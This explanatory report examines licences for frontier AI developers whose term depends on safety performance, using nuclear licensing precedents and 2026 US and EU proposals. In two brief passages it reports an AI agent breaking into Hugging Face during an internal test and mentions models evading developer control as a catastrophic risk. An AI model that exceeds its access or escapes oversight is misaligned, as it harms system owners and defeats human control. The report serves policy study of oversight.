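# Licences for frontier AI developers whose length depends on safety performance

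## What is a licence whose length depends on safety performance?

A licence is official permission to do something that would be unlawful without it. Governments license activities that can badly hurt people who had no say in them, such as running a nuclear reactor or storing explosives. Some licences last indefinitely, while others, such as Canadian reactor licences and Australian licences for hazardous chemical sites, have an end date. Under conditional tenure, the length or renewal of a licence depends on the holder's safety performance so far. It is an open question whether this could work for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability.

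### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from nuclear regulation. *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* (2026), a draft guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, defines a licence as a legal document by which a regulator authorises specified activities. The holder, or licensee, bears overall responsibility for the facility. A licence's term is the period for which it is valid. The term can be a set number of years (the guide gives 10 and 40 as examples) or a stage in the plant's life, such as construction. A licence can also have no fixed term and run until the regulator formally ends it.

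Renewal is a new decision to permit the activity after the current term ends. Before the term ends, a regulator can suspend the licence, which withdraws permission temporarily, or revoke it, which withdraws permission permanently. A regulator can also amend a licence, for instance by adding a condition, which is a binding requirement specific to that licence.

Safety performance means how well a licence holder controls the risks it creates, as shown by outcomes, practices and tests. Holders often argue for it in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough in a stated setting. Holders of British nuclear site licences must produce safety cases. *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, from 39 Essex Chambers, quotes the standard licence condition, which defines a safety case as documentation that justifies safety in every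 phase from design to decommissioning.

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to AI and divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Their illustrative objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. The arguments explain why the system meets that objective, the evidence (test results, reports from outside experts) supports the arguments, and the scope states the conditions under which the case holds. The reader assumes the system is unsafe unless the argument convinces them otherwise. Critics say a safety case can give false assurance, since a good one is hard to write and hard to review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

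The same paper defines frontier developers as organisations that design and train complete frontier systems. The definition excludes firms that build products on someone else's model.

### One bad inspection, four kinds of licence

Eastmere, an imaginary chemical plant, keeps a large tank of chlorine. Three years into its licence, inspectors find that forty safety valves are overdue for testing and that someone has switched off a gas alarm because it kept sounding. No one has been hurt. The consequences for Eastmere depend a good deal on the kind of licence it holds.

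Suppose Eastmere's licence has a fixed term of five years, with routine renewal for another five for any holder that files complete papers, pays the fee and has no open violations. The inspectors order the company to test the valves and reconnect the alarm, and it does both within a month. Two years later Eastmere applies for renewal and gets another five years, as does a neighbouring plant with a spotless record. The company has paid for the repairs and perhaps a fine, but the inspection has had no effect on its licence.

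When the term varies with performance, the regulator announces in advance that a holder with a strong record can get ten years and one with a weak record as few as two. When Eastmere applies, the regulator weighs the valves, the alarm and whatever the company has done since, and grants two years. The company has to start on its next application almost at once. Its bank sees that the licence will expire before the loan does, and the manager who let the tests slide has to explain the short term to the board. Over twenty years, a plant on two-year terms faces ten licensing decisions, compared with two for a plant on ten-year terms. This is the simplest form of conditional tenure. In a variant, every licence runs for the same number of years and the holder's record affects only whether it is renewed.

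Great Britain instead gives its nuclear sites indefinite licences and requires periodic safety reviews, which are scheduled reassessments of a facility that happen whether or not its licence expires. According to *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), a guide from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a site licence can remain valid from construction to the last stages of clean-up. It typically carries 36 standard conditions, and condition 15 requires the holder to review its safety case periodically. ONR's guidance for inspectors describes tiers of review: short ones every year or at each planned shutdown, a full one about every ten years that looks ahead over the rest of the plant's life, and exceptional ones after an incident.

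If Eastmere held an indefinite licence, the valves and the alarm could lead to an exceptional review. The regulator could also impose a hold point, a stage that the company may not pass without consent, and refuse consent until the maintenance was in order. An exceptional review can be as thorough as any renewal. The IAEA guide treats the two as closely related. Where a licence has a term, the review may form part of the renewal, and after the review the regulator may renew, amend, suspend or revoke the licence. But under an indefinite licence, Eastmere would never face a date on which it had to stop unless somebody decided that it could continue.

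The last arrangement is an indefinite licence that the regulator can revoke, with no scheduled review. Forty late valve tests hardly justify closing a factory, so the regulator orders repairs and the licence continues. If inspectors find the same neglect in year six and again in year nine, revocation is considered only if someone at the regulator decides the pattern is bad enough to open a case. Regulators can usually revoke licences under the other arrangements too, but here revocation is the only way a licence comes into question. Some regulators also seldom revoke a licence against the holder's wishes. ONR can revoke a site licence at its discretion, but in practice the licensee usually starts the process by applying to have all or part of a site released from the regime.

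### What changes when a licence expires

A company whose licence has no end date can keep operating if the regulator fails to act, whether because it is short of staff, unsure of its evidence or under pressure from a minister. An end date means the company has to act first, because the licence lapses unless the company applies to renew it and the regulator agrees.

People often add that the burden of proof also moves, because the regulator must show that the holder is unfit to have a licence revoked, whereas the holder must show that it is fit to have one renewed. This difference matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose half the inspectors think Eastmere has reformed and half think it only tidied up for their visit. Eastmere keeps its licence if the regulator has to prove unfitness, but loses it if the company has to prove fitness.

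Good authority supports treating a renewal as a fresh application. Under the principles in the IAEA guide, a regulator should grant or renew a licence only after confirming that the activity will pose no undue risk and that the applicant has the organisation, staff and money to meet its obligations. In 1937 the British trade paper Commercial Motor explained to hauliers in *Seeking a Renewal* that a "renewal" was strictly a new licence replacing the old one, and that capital already invested in a business was not an adequate reason to let it continue. First-time applicants clearly carry the burden of proof, which an Ontario court reaffirmed in a home builder's case in 2024, as Law Times reported in *License Appeal Tribunal ruling flipped gatekeeping function 'on its head' said judge*.

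But the burden of proof does not always move back to the licence holder at expiry. Solicitors Journal's *Burden of proof in licensing appeals* sets out an English view that the applicant must satisfy the authority at the outset, but an authority that later wants to revoke, suspend or not renew the licence must itself establish the grounds, because "it is not for the licence holder endlessly to prove" its fitness. In American explosives law, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Revocation or denial of renewal* (2019) also puts the burden on the government at a hearing on either revocation or non-renewal. The government need only show, by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), that the responsible official had reason to believe the holder was not entitled to the licence. In Florida, a court held in *Dubin v. Department of Business Regulation* (1972) that a board must file reasonably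 specific charges before it refuses to renew a licence.

English law has been inconsistent about who bears the burden of proof even when a licence is revoked, where it seems most natural for the regulator to bear it. In *A M Richardson t/a D J Travel Consultants* (2001), the Transport Tribunal required the licence holder to prove that it was still of good repute. Four years later, in *Muck It Ltd v Merritt*, the Court of Appeal held that the official who revokes a goods vehicle licence must establish good cause. The High Court took a similar view in a taxi driver's case, described in Local Government Lawyer's *Burden of proof on authorities in taxi licensing revocation appeals*. Local Government Lawyer's *Taxi driver licence appeals* sets out the contrary argument that anyone who appeals against an official decision, including a taxi driver, must show that it was wrong.

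An end date by itself changes who has to act first, but it shifts the burden of proof only if the law provides for that. A legislature that wanted conditional tenure would have to require in the statute that the holder prove its fitness at each renewal. Otherwise, courts might treat a refusal to renew as a revocation, and the regulator would have to prove much the same case as it would to revoke the licence, though it would at least have to decide by a known date.

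The hazard also remains after a licence expires. A reactor whose licence has run out still contains radioactive fuel, so the IAEA wants the operator to stay responsible for safety until the regulator releases the operator from that duty. The draft also recommends arrangements to prevent a licence from lapsing. ONR can still issue directions to a site after revocation, but it warns that directions give it weaker and less flexible control than licence conditions. A regulator that lets a licence lapse may therefore lose some control over the company it trusts least, unless the law keeps the safety duties in force after permission to operate ends.

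### What conditional tenure needs

The length of a licence can influence a developer's safety performance only if three conditions hold. If any of them fails, conditional tenure becomes, in practice, a fixed term with routine renewal.

The regulator has to be able to observe safety performance. This was easy at Eastmere, because inspectors could count valves. The number of overdue tests is a leading indicator, which measures the condition of safeguards before harm happens. An accident count is a lagging indicator, which measures harm that has already happened. A regulator that can see neither will reward something else, such as neat paperwork or luck.

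The term also has to be long enough for the regulator to observe that performance. Eastmere's two years after the inspection gave it time to show whether it had changed its maintenance or only cleared a backlog. The time needed depends on the type of evidence. Late valve tests pile up within months, but serious accidents are so rare that several years without one prove little. A longer term provides better evidence, but it also lets a careless holder keep its permission for longer.

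Finally, the regulator must be able to refuse renewal. It needs the legal power, the staff to build a case that will hold up in court, and enough political backing to bear the consequences when a plant closes. Refusing renewal is harder than rejecting a new applicant, which has usually not started operating. When ONR rejects an application for a nuclear site licence, its chief inspector writes to the applicant with reasons. The applicant has no statutory right of appeal, but it can ask for a review of the process, seek judicial review, or fix the application and try again. A company seeking renewal already has workers and customers, and if everyone expects the regulator to give way for their sake, a two-year term only adds paperwork.

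### Why the idea attracts attention for AI

One attraction of a licence that ends on a known date is that the regulator must revisit it without waiting for a new law, which matters because AI systems change faster than legislatures can rewrite rules. Buhl and colleagues make a similar argument for safety cases. Future systems are poorly understood and safeguards are evolving quickly, so highly specific commitments made in advance may not suit them, whereas a safety case lets the developer choose methods that fit the system at hand. Their sketch of a safety case also includes an expiry condition. It leaves a margin for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and from scaffolding, the software that people build around a model, and a further margin for additional training. Once the system has passed those margins, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

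The other attraction is that a regulator would not have to decide at the outset whether to trust a new and little-known company with a ten-year licence. It could start the company on a short term and lengthen it as evidence accumulates. Lengthening the term assumes that a developer's conduct with one model is a guide to its conduct with the next. At Eastmere the assumption is reasonable, because the chlorine tank in year eight is the same tank the inspectors saw in year three. But by year eight a frontier developer will have trained several new models, each perhaps able to do harm that the earlier ones could not.

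## Are frontier AI developers licensed today, and does any proposal tie a licence's length to safety?

As of early December 2026, no US statute requires a frontier developer to hold a licence, and none of the main frontier AI bills in Congress would require one. None of the laws and proposals described here ties the length of a developer's permission to its safety record. The closest is a plan for company charters that would need reapproval every ten years, which its sponsor has not yet turned into a bill. In the summer of 2026, though, the federal government kept the newest models of two companies off the open market for weeks, and critics said this amounted to licensing without a law.

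### The first proposals

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capability and be able to revoke the licence. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework in which an independent oversight body would license companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for risky uses such as facial recognition. Licensed companies would have to test their models before deployment and report incidents. Neither proposal gave the licence an end date, so both most resemble the last arrangement in the Eastmere example, an indefinite licence that a regulator can revoke.

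Researchers and campaigners have considered licensing particular activities. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, discusses requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to train one. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that the largest projects need approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, much as regulators approve drugs and aircraft. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes separate licences for training runs, large computing sites and applications built on the resulting models.

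Conditional tenure depends a good deal on what the government licenses. Permission for a training run expires when the run ends, so there is nothing to renew. A deployment licence could have an end date, but the record behind it would cover only one model, which the developer may replace within a year. A licence held by a company or by the operator of a computing site lasts long enough for inspectors to build the kind of record they had on Eastmere.

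### Release by permission in the summer of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed the White House. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the order told a group led by the National Security Agency to write a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to thirty days before release. The order also stated that it did not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

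Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, and Anthropic had to withdraw both from public use. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to De Mooy. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The company said the government had asked for the limited preview and knew who was taking part. Altman wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August, but it has declined to publish it.

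The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to a licensing regime. The government decides what standards a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public can use it. No act of Congress gives it that role, and outsiders cannot see the criteria.

A licence is permission without which an activity is unlawful. The export controls come close to this, because Anthropic had to withdraw two models it had been offering to the public. OpenAI, however, agreed to a request. The think tank responds that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and De Mooy also suspects developers decided that resisting would be worse for them than complying. That is plausible, but the evidence is mostly the timing, and OpenAI says the request came during its regular contact with the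 government.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* gives a milder reading of the secrecy, arguing that the government has little to hide because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. On this view, the thirty days mainly give officials a head start in understanding what is coming. De Mooy accepts that review before release is reasonable in principle, but points out that export control has long combined secret assessments with public thresholds. Companies that sold encryption could look up the key length at which the rules applied, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

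The arrangement has no fixed term and no renewal. A model that the government has cleared can stay on sale indefinitely unless officials change their minds. Developers have never seen the criteria, so they cannot build a record of meeting them, and even a well-meaning official would find it hard to reward safety. The Center for American Progress worries more that an official might act in bad faith, clearing a favoured company's model while holding back a rival's.

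### The FRONTIER Act would license the verifiers

The most detailed bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would license the organisations that check AI developers rather than the developers themselves. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 as H.R. 9925. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would require developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years to hire an independent verifier that holds a federal licence.

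To get a licence, a would-be verifier submits a plan to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan sets out how the verifier will assess a developer, prescribe corrections and keep its methods up to date with the technology. The Under Secretary can grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.

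The verifier then judges whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few dangers, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The level is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is much looser than the numerical limit Buhl and colleagues used as an illustration. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about whether a developer meets it, since each would have to estimate both the benefits and the risk.

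Under the bill, the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence on any of at least six grounds. Four concern the verifier's conduct: its plan was materially misleading, it strayed from the plan in a way that impaired its work, it lost its independence, or it broke its other duties under the Act. A fifth is that technical change has made its methods obsolete.

The sixth finding ties a verifier's licence fairly strictly to safety performance. A verifier loses its licence if models it has verified fail to reach acceptable mitigation, unless it can prove that it identified the problem in a report and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure came from the developer's refusal to carry out that fix. For example, if thieves steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) because they were poorly protected, the verifier loses its licence if it missed the weakness,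 but keeps it if it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer refused to make.

The bill gives these licences no stated term, though the Under Secretary would write the detailed licensing rules. The finding on obsolete methods partly substitutes for an expiry date, but someone at the Commerce Department has to notice that the methods are out of date and open a case. With an expiry date, the methods would come up for review automatically.

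### An annual filing that ignores safety

The bill also creates something very like a one-year licence for a wider group of developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Starting a year after enactment, these companies may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which they must renew every year for a fee.

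The statement, however, covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and points of contact. The bill lists no grounds for the Under Secretary to reject a complete statement. A company that operated without one would pay $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which would do little to deter a business that has spent a billion dollars on development.

Another part of the bill requires reports that could make the annual filing meaningful. Verifiers must report on the largest developers at least every six months, and the Under Secretary can order extra assessments after an incident or a major change to a model. The developer has fourteen days to say how it will address the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. If a verifier later learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report that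 within a week.

The bill does not connect these reports to the annual filing. A developer whose verifier finds serious weaknesses in March can still renew its disclosure statement in June by confirming its address and owners. A developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, denying the verifier access or not filing its responses, but not for a poor assessment alone.

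### A ban that expires

The bill would, however, let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on a developer on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, so by 10 April. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on 15 April, unless the Secretary has made a full written finding and issued a final order by then. A final order issued on 15 April runs for 90 days and lapses on 14 July. The Secretary can renew it for up to another 90 days, any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that date.

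This is the reverse of a fixed-term licence, because the company can start again if the government does nothing before 14 July. The company can also ask at any time for the order to end, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

Defying an order carries much heavier penalties than missing a filing, up to $10 million a day and ten years in prison for a wilful violation. An order also covers later versions of the model and, unless it provides otherwise, new models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. Without that rule, a developer could evade a suspension by retraining.

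If the bill had been law in June, it might well have changed how the government dealt with Anthropic. It makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could go to court to block any other restriction based substantially on that risk. The rule would not cover export controls imposed for a different reason, so the bill's effect would depend largely on the reason officials gave.

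### The other drafts in Congress

Trahan has been reworking the bill since its introduction. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits on the use of AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him. She published a summary of the new version on 19 November. A week later she had not released the bill text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

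*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. The largest developers would test their models, publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to regular review by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. The draft defines the danger that justifies stopping a model in much the same way as the FRONTIER Act, but it gives the government less power. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can act without a judge's approval, and the developer can go to court only once the order is final, unless it challenges the law itself as unconstitutional. Anthropic has an obvious interest in requiring a judge's approval, since an agency had shut down two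 of its models a few months earlier, but the requirement would also protect any other developer in a dispute with the administration.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of the proposed SAFE AI Act on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, outside checks, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". States could adopt stronger rules. The announcement doesn't mention a licence for developers, and the sponsors were still asking experts for comments before writing the bill.

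The narrower AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill remains in the House Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast points to a gap in the bill, which covers incidents outside structured testing and systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach began during an internal test of an unreleased model.

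Among the proposals from congressional leaders on AI, Senator Maria Cantwell's comes closest to a licence for deployment. She published the plan on 7 October, and MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* summarises it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would set safety standards, and independent auditors would verify that a developer met them before it released a covered model. This check could block a release, but the developer would not hold a time-limited licence afterwards.

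Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January, while a Republican remains president. The law firm Crowell & Moring finds support in both parties for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

### A ten-year charter

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act is the only federal proposal that would give AI companies fixed-term licences. It would require every AI company to hold a federal charter to do business in the United States, and it draws on how the government oversees national banks (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI*, 2026).

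Rep. Pramila Jayapal's proposal would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get approval from Congress, and smaller ones from a new National AI Charter Authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Charters would need reapproval every ten years. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and each company would have an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board. High-risk systems would also have to be tested in isolated government facilities and then get separate federal approval before release.

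The plan sets a ten-year term with renewal, and the forty quarterly certifications made over that term could serve as evidence for the renewal decision. The published accounts do not explain what reapproval would depend on. If the authority had to weigh the company's safety record, the charter would be a form of conditional tenure, but the safest company would still receive the same ten years as one that barely passed.

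Ten years is also a long time in this industry. A charter granted in 2016, OpenAI's first full year, would only now be coming up for reapproval. In the meantime, the government would have to rely on approving individual systems and on emergency shutdowns ordered by federal safety inspectors. Almost all frontier developers are worth far more than $1 billion, so Congress would grant their first charters. If it also handled reapprovals, a company's future would depend on a vote of legislators, who could consider much besides its safety.

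The plan covers far more than safety. For example, it would ban companies from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems, and Jayapal confirmed at a December event that Amazon would have to divest one or the other, as Saxena (2026) reports in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*. This breadth makes the charter harder to pass than a licence confined to catastrophic risk. The plan is still a framework with no bill text and does not yet define "AI company".

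### State and European law

The states have moved ahead of Congress, but they have mainly relied on disclosure. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July FRONTIER Act, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the state frontier safety laws the bill was aimed at. The July text would stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its definition of audits covers any requirement related to catastrophic risk that developers obtain "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" before developing or releasing a model. That wording would probably rule out a state licence for frontier developers, whether or not its length depended on safety. Trahan's rewrite might allow one, because it would leave stronger state laws in place.

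The European Union's AI Act (2024) does not license frontier developers either. A company that trains a general-purpose model above a computing threshold must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it for refusing.

The Act does contain permissions that expire. Some high-risk systems, such as certain biometric tools, need a certificate from an outside testing body. The certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and the provider can extend it only after a reassessment. The testing body can also suspend or withdraw it if the system no longer meets the requirements. But each certificate covers a particular system, the maximum length is the same for every provider, and a company's record on its other products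 does not affect how long the certificate lasts.

### Whether to license developers at all

The basic argument for licensing is that some harms are too large to put right afterwards. A developer that contributed to thousands of deaths could not compensate the victims, and a fine would come too late to help them. A licence lets the government ask for evidence before the danger exists. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, made a related argument when she endorsed Jayapal's plan. Governments already set conditions for anyone who wants to open a bank, sell medicines or run a reactor, and she saw no reason to treat AI companies differently.

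The comparison with drugs and nuclear power gives the case only limited support. A drug regulator can ask for a clinical trial, and a nuclear regulator can inspect a cooling pump. If Semafor is right that nobody can yet certify an AI model as safe, an AI licensing office would have to judge something easier to observe, such as the quality of a company's paperwork. A licence granted on that basis could do harm by falsely reassuring people. Supporters can reply that regulators learn by doing the job, and that waiting for a mature science of AI safety leaves the decision to the developers.

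Licensing also burdens small companies more than large ones, which can protect large companies from competition. A company with thousands of employees can assign a department to its application, while a start-up may have to give up part of its research. Thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act reduce this problem by exempting smaller firms, but licensing still concentrates power in whoever grants the licence, which was the concern of critics of the administration's conduct in June.

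Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, proposed an alternative in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Government would authorise private bodies to set standards and certify developers, and developers could choose whether to take part. Those that did would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Private bodies can hire specialists and revise their standards faster than an agency can, and no official could veto a new model. But the developer most in need of supervision could decline it. Private bodies that compete for developers' business may also be tempted to be lenient.

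Like the FRONTIER Act, California's SB 813 would give a conditional permission to certifiers rather than developers. In the version introduced in 2025, the attorney general would designate private certifiers for renewable three-year periods and could revoke a designation early. A developer that lost its certification could keep operating, but with less protection in court. For a company facing large lawsuits, losing that protection might matter almost as much as losing a licence. A certifier could in principle give longer certificates to developers with better safety records.

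In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan addressed a different question: whether rules should apply to models or to the companies that make them. They favoured companies, perhaps identified by how much they spend on AI research and development. A computing threshold for models can go out of date as methods change, and some dangers arise before a model reaches the public, for instance when a developer uses a powerful system internally or fails to protect it from theft. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach, since it sorts developers by revenue and spending.

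Conditional tenure needs the same focus on the company, because a safety record has to belong to something that outlasts a single model. But a government can regulate companies without licensing them. It could supervise the largest developers permanently and review them on a schedule, as ONR does with nuclear sites, without setting an expiry date on their permission to operate.

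## How do nuclear regulators decide how long a licence lasts?

Nuclear regulators have decades of experience with both licences that expire and permanent licences with scheduled reviews. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Practices with Respect to Licence Periods/Terms for Nuclear Facilities* (2002) compares 16 countries with nuclear power plants. Eleven of them, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, licensed a reactor for its lifetime. The other five set fixed terms, the shortest in Canada (two to five years) and the longest in the United States (40 years).

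Canada is the most useful case, because its licence terms have changed a great deal and its regulator publishes the arguments over each one. In September 2025 the Darlington station, east of Toronto, received a 20-year licence, the longest any Canadian nuclear station has held. Its operator, Ontario Power Generation, said the term reflected the station's strong performance (*CNSC issues 20-year operating licence for Darlington*, 2025). If that is right, Canada already has a form of licence whose length depends on performance, but the regulator's decisions support the operator's claim only in part.

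### Canada's two-year licences and the 2002 reform

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission consists of a staff and a tribunal. The staff inspect plants and make recommendations. The tribunal, usually called the Commission, has up to seven members and decides after a public hearing. By law it must ask whether the applicant is qualified and will adequately protect the environment, health, safety and national security, and meet Canada's international obligations. This yes-or-no test determines whether the applicant gets a licence, but not how many years it should last.

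For many years Canada's regulator issued almost every licence for two years, a practice the OECD agency called unique in the nuclear world. Renewal depended on satisfactory safety performance, but Canada did not require periodic safety reviews, and nobody regularly re-examined a plant's overall design. Over ten years, a Canadian operator on two-year terms would face five renewal decisions by the regulator's tribunal. A Belgian operator with a permanent licence would go through one comprehensive review, but that review may well have been more searching than the Canadian renewals.

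In 2002 staff at Canada's nuclear regulator proposed licence terms that varied with the activity and its risks. Power reactors could get up to five years, and staff would report on them to the Commission every year. Services that measure workers' radiation doses could hold a licence indefinitely. Anyone starting a new activity without a proven track record would normally get two years. In a note to the proposal, the staff wrote that the five-year limit for reactors might rise once Canada introduced periodic safety reviews, so they already saw those reviews as a partial substitute for frequent renewal.

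The staff also wrote seven criteria for recommending a term. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *A Licence Renewal Amendment* (2023) sets them out. In shortened form, they are:

- The term suits the licensed activity.
- The holder understands the hazards well and can predict their effects.
- The holder has a management system that keeps its safety work effective.
- Both the holder and the regulator run effective compliance programmes.
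- The holder has a consistent and good history of operation and compliance.
- The term fits the regulator's rules on fees.
- The term fits the facility's planning cycle and any major changes the holder intends to make.

Of the seven criteria, only operating history directly concerns how safely the holder has behaved. The criteria on management systems and compliance overlap with it, while the others concern the hazard, fees and timing. The staff apply all seven by judgement, without a formula, so an operator cannot work out how many years a poor rating would take off its licence.

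The 2023 document applies the criteria to a small research reactor at the Royal Military College of Canada. The college first asked for a ten-year licence, then eleven months later changed only the length, to 20 years. Staff supported the longer term. They noted that the college had earned satisfactory ratings in every area each year and had never had an injury that made a worker miss work. They also noted that the reactor was of a very low-risk type and that its new fuel should last about 35 years. The safety record was the same for both requests, so it could justify a long licence without showing whether ten or 20 years was the right length.

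The reform also had practical aims. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission said in its *Report on Public Proceedings and Decisions 2002-2003* (2003) that it had issued several longer licences to holders that met stringent criteria. It expected these licences to help companies plan and to free its staff to check compliance. The previous year it had introduced a new system for rating safety performance, which it said would make its expectations clearer to licence holders and the public (Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, 2002).

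Longer terms did not eliminate the paperwork, because much of it had little to do with how often a licence expired. *CNSC Power Reactor Operating Licence Reform* (Lafrenière, 2010) describes a reactor licence that was amended 31 times between 2004 and 2009. Staff and the operator exchanged more than 1,400 letters a year. Lafrenière, a director at the regulator, blamed the licences' practice of citing individual company documents, which meant that even a minor change to one of them could require a decision by the Commission. The regulator's remedy was to move the technical detail into a handbook that staff could update.

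### Point Lepreau in 2006

Point Lepreau is a single-reactor nuclear station in New Brunswick. In 2005 its operator, a subsidiary of NB Power, asked for a five-year licence, the longest the staff's scheme allowed for a power reactor. In that time it planned to shut the plant for 18 months to replace the reactor's fuel channels and other parts, so that the plant could run for another 25 to 30 years.

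Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission staff applied their 2002 criteria and recommended the full five years even though the plant's fire protection did not meet requirements, according to the Commission's *Record of Proceedings, Including Reasons for Decision* (2006). They considered the remaining risk acceptably low, saw steady improvement and expected the operator to comply by April 2008. The plant's emergency preparedness programme exceeded expectations. The Commission agreed to five years, so the failing grade for fire protection did not shorten the licence.

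Some objectors wanted a licence of 18 to 24 months, in line with the shutdown. The Commission instead addressed the shutdown by requiring a public hearing before the operator could reload fuel and by keeping the decision to approve the restart for itself, although staff had suggested that one of their own officers make it. It also asked staff to report publicly on the plant's safety every year.

The restart condition suited the problem better than an early end date would have. The work lasted until 2012, so even the five-year licence, which ran to June 2011, expired before the plant returned to service. A condition tied to the restart applies however late the project runs, as long as any new licence repeats it.

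### Point Lepreau in 2022

By 2022 Point Lepreau was nearing the end of another five-year licence, and NB Power asked for 25 years to cover the rest of the plant's operating life. According to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Record of Decision* (2022), the company cited international practice, advances in regulation and the reliable safety performance of the Canadian nuclear industry as a whole.

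Staff recommended a 20-year licence, ending in June 2042. That would be 30 years after the rebuilt plant returned to service, and the operator expected the rebuild to extend the plant's life by 30 years. Staff foresaw few changes at the plant and said they would supervise it just as closely whatever the length of the licence.

Many of the 243 people and groups that took part in the hearing process disagreed about how long the licence should last. The Passamaquoddy Recognition Group, which represents the Peskotomuhkati, asked for three years, because Wabanaki law stresses regularly revisiting and renewing relationships. Mi'gmawe'l Tplu'taqnn, a Mi'gmaq organisation, thought five or ten years would encourage open discussion. The Canadian Nuclear Workers' Council worried that a longer licence would weaken accountability, and its representative said an approaching hearing often prompts engagement.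 Staff answered that the public had other ways to reach the Commission, and that fewer renewals would leave more time for detailed discussion of particular topics.

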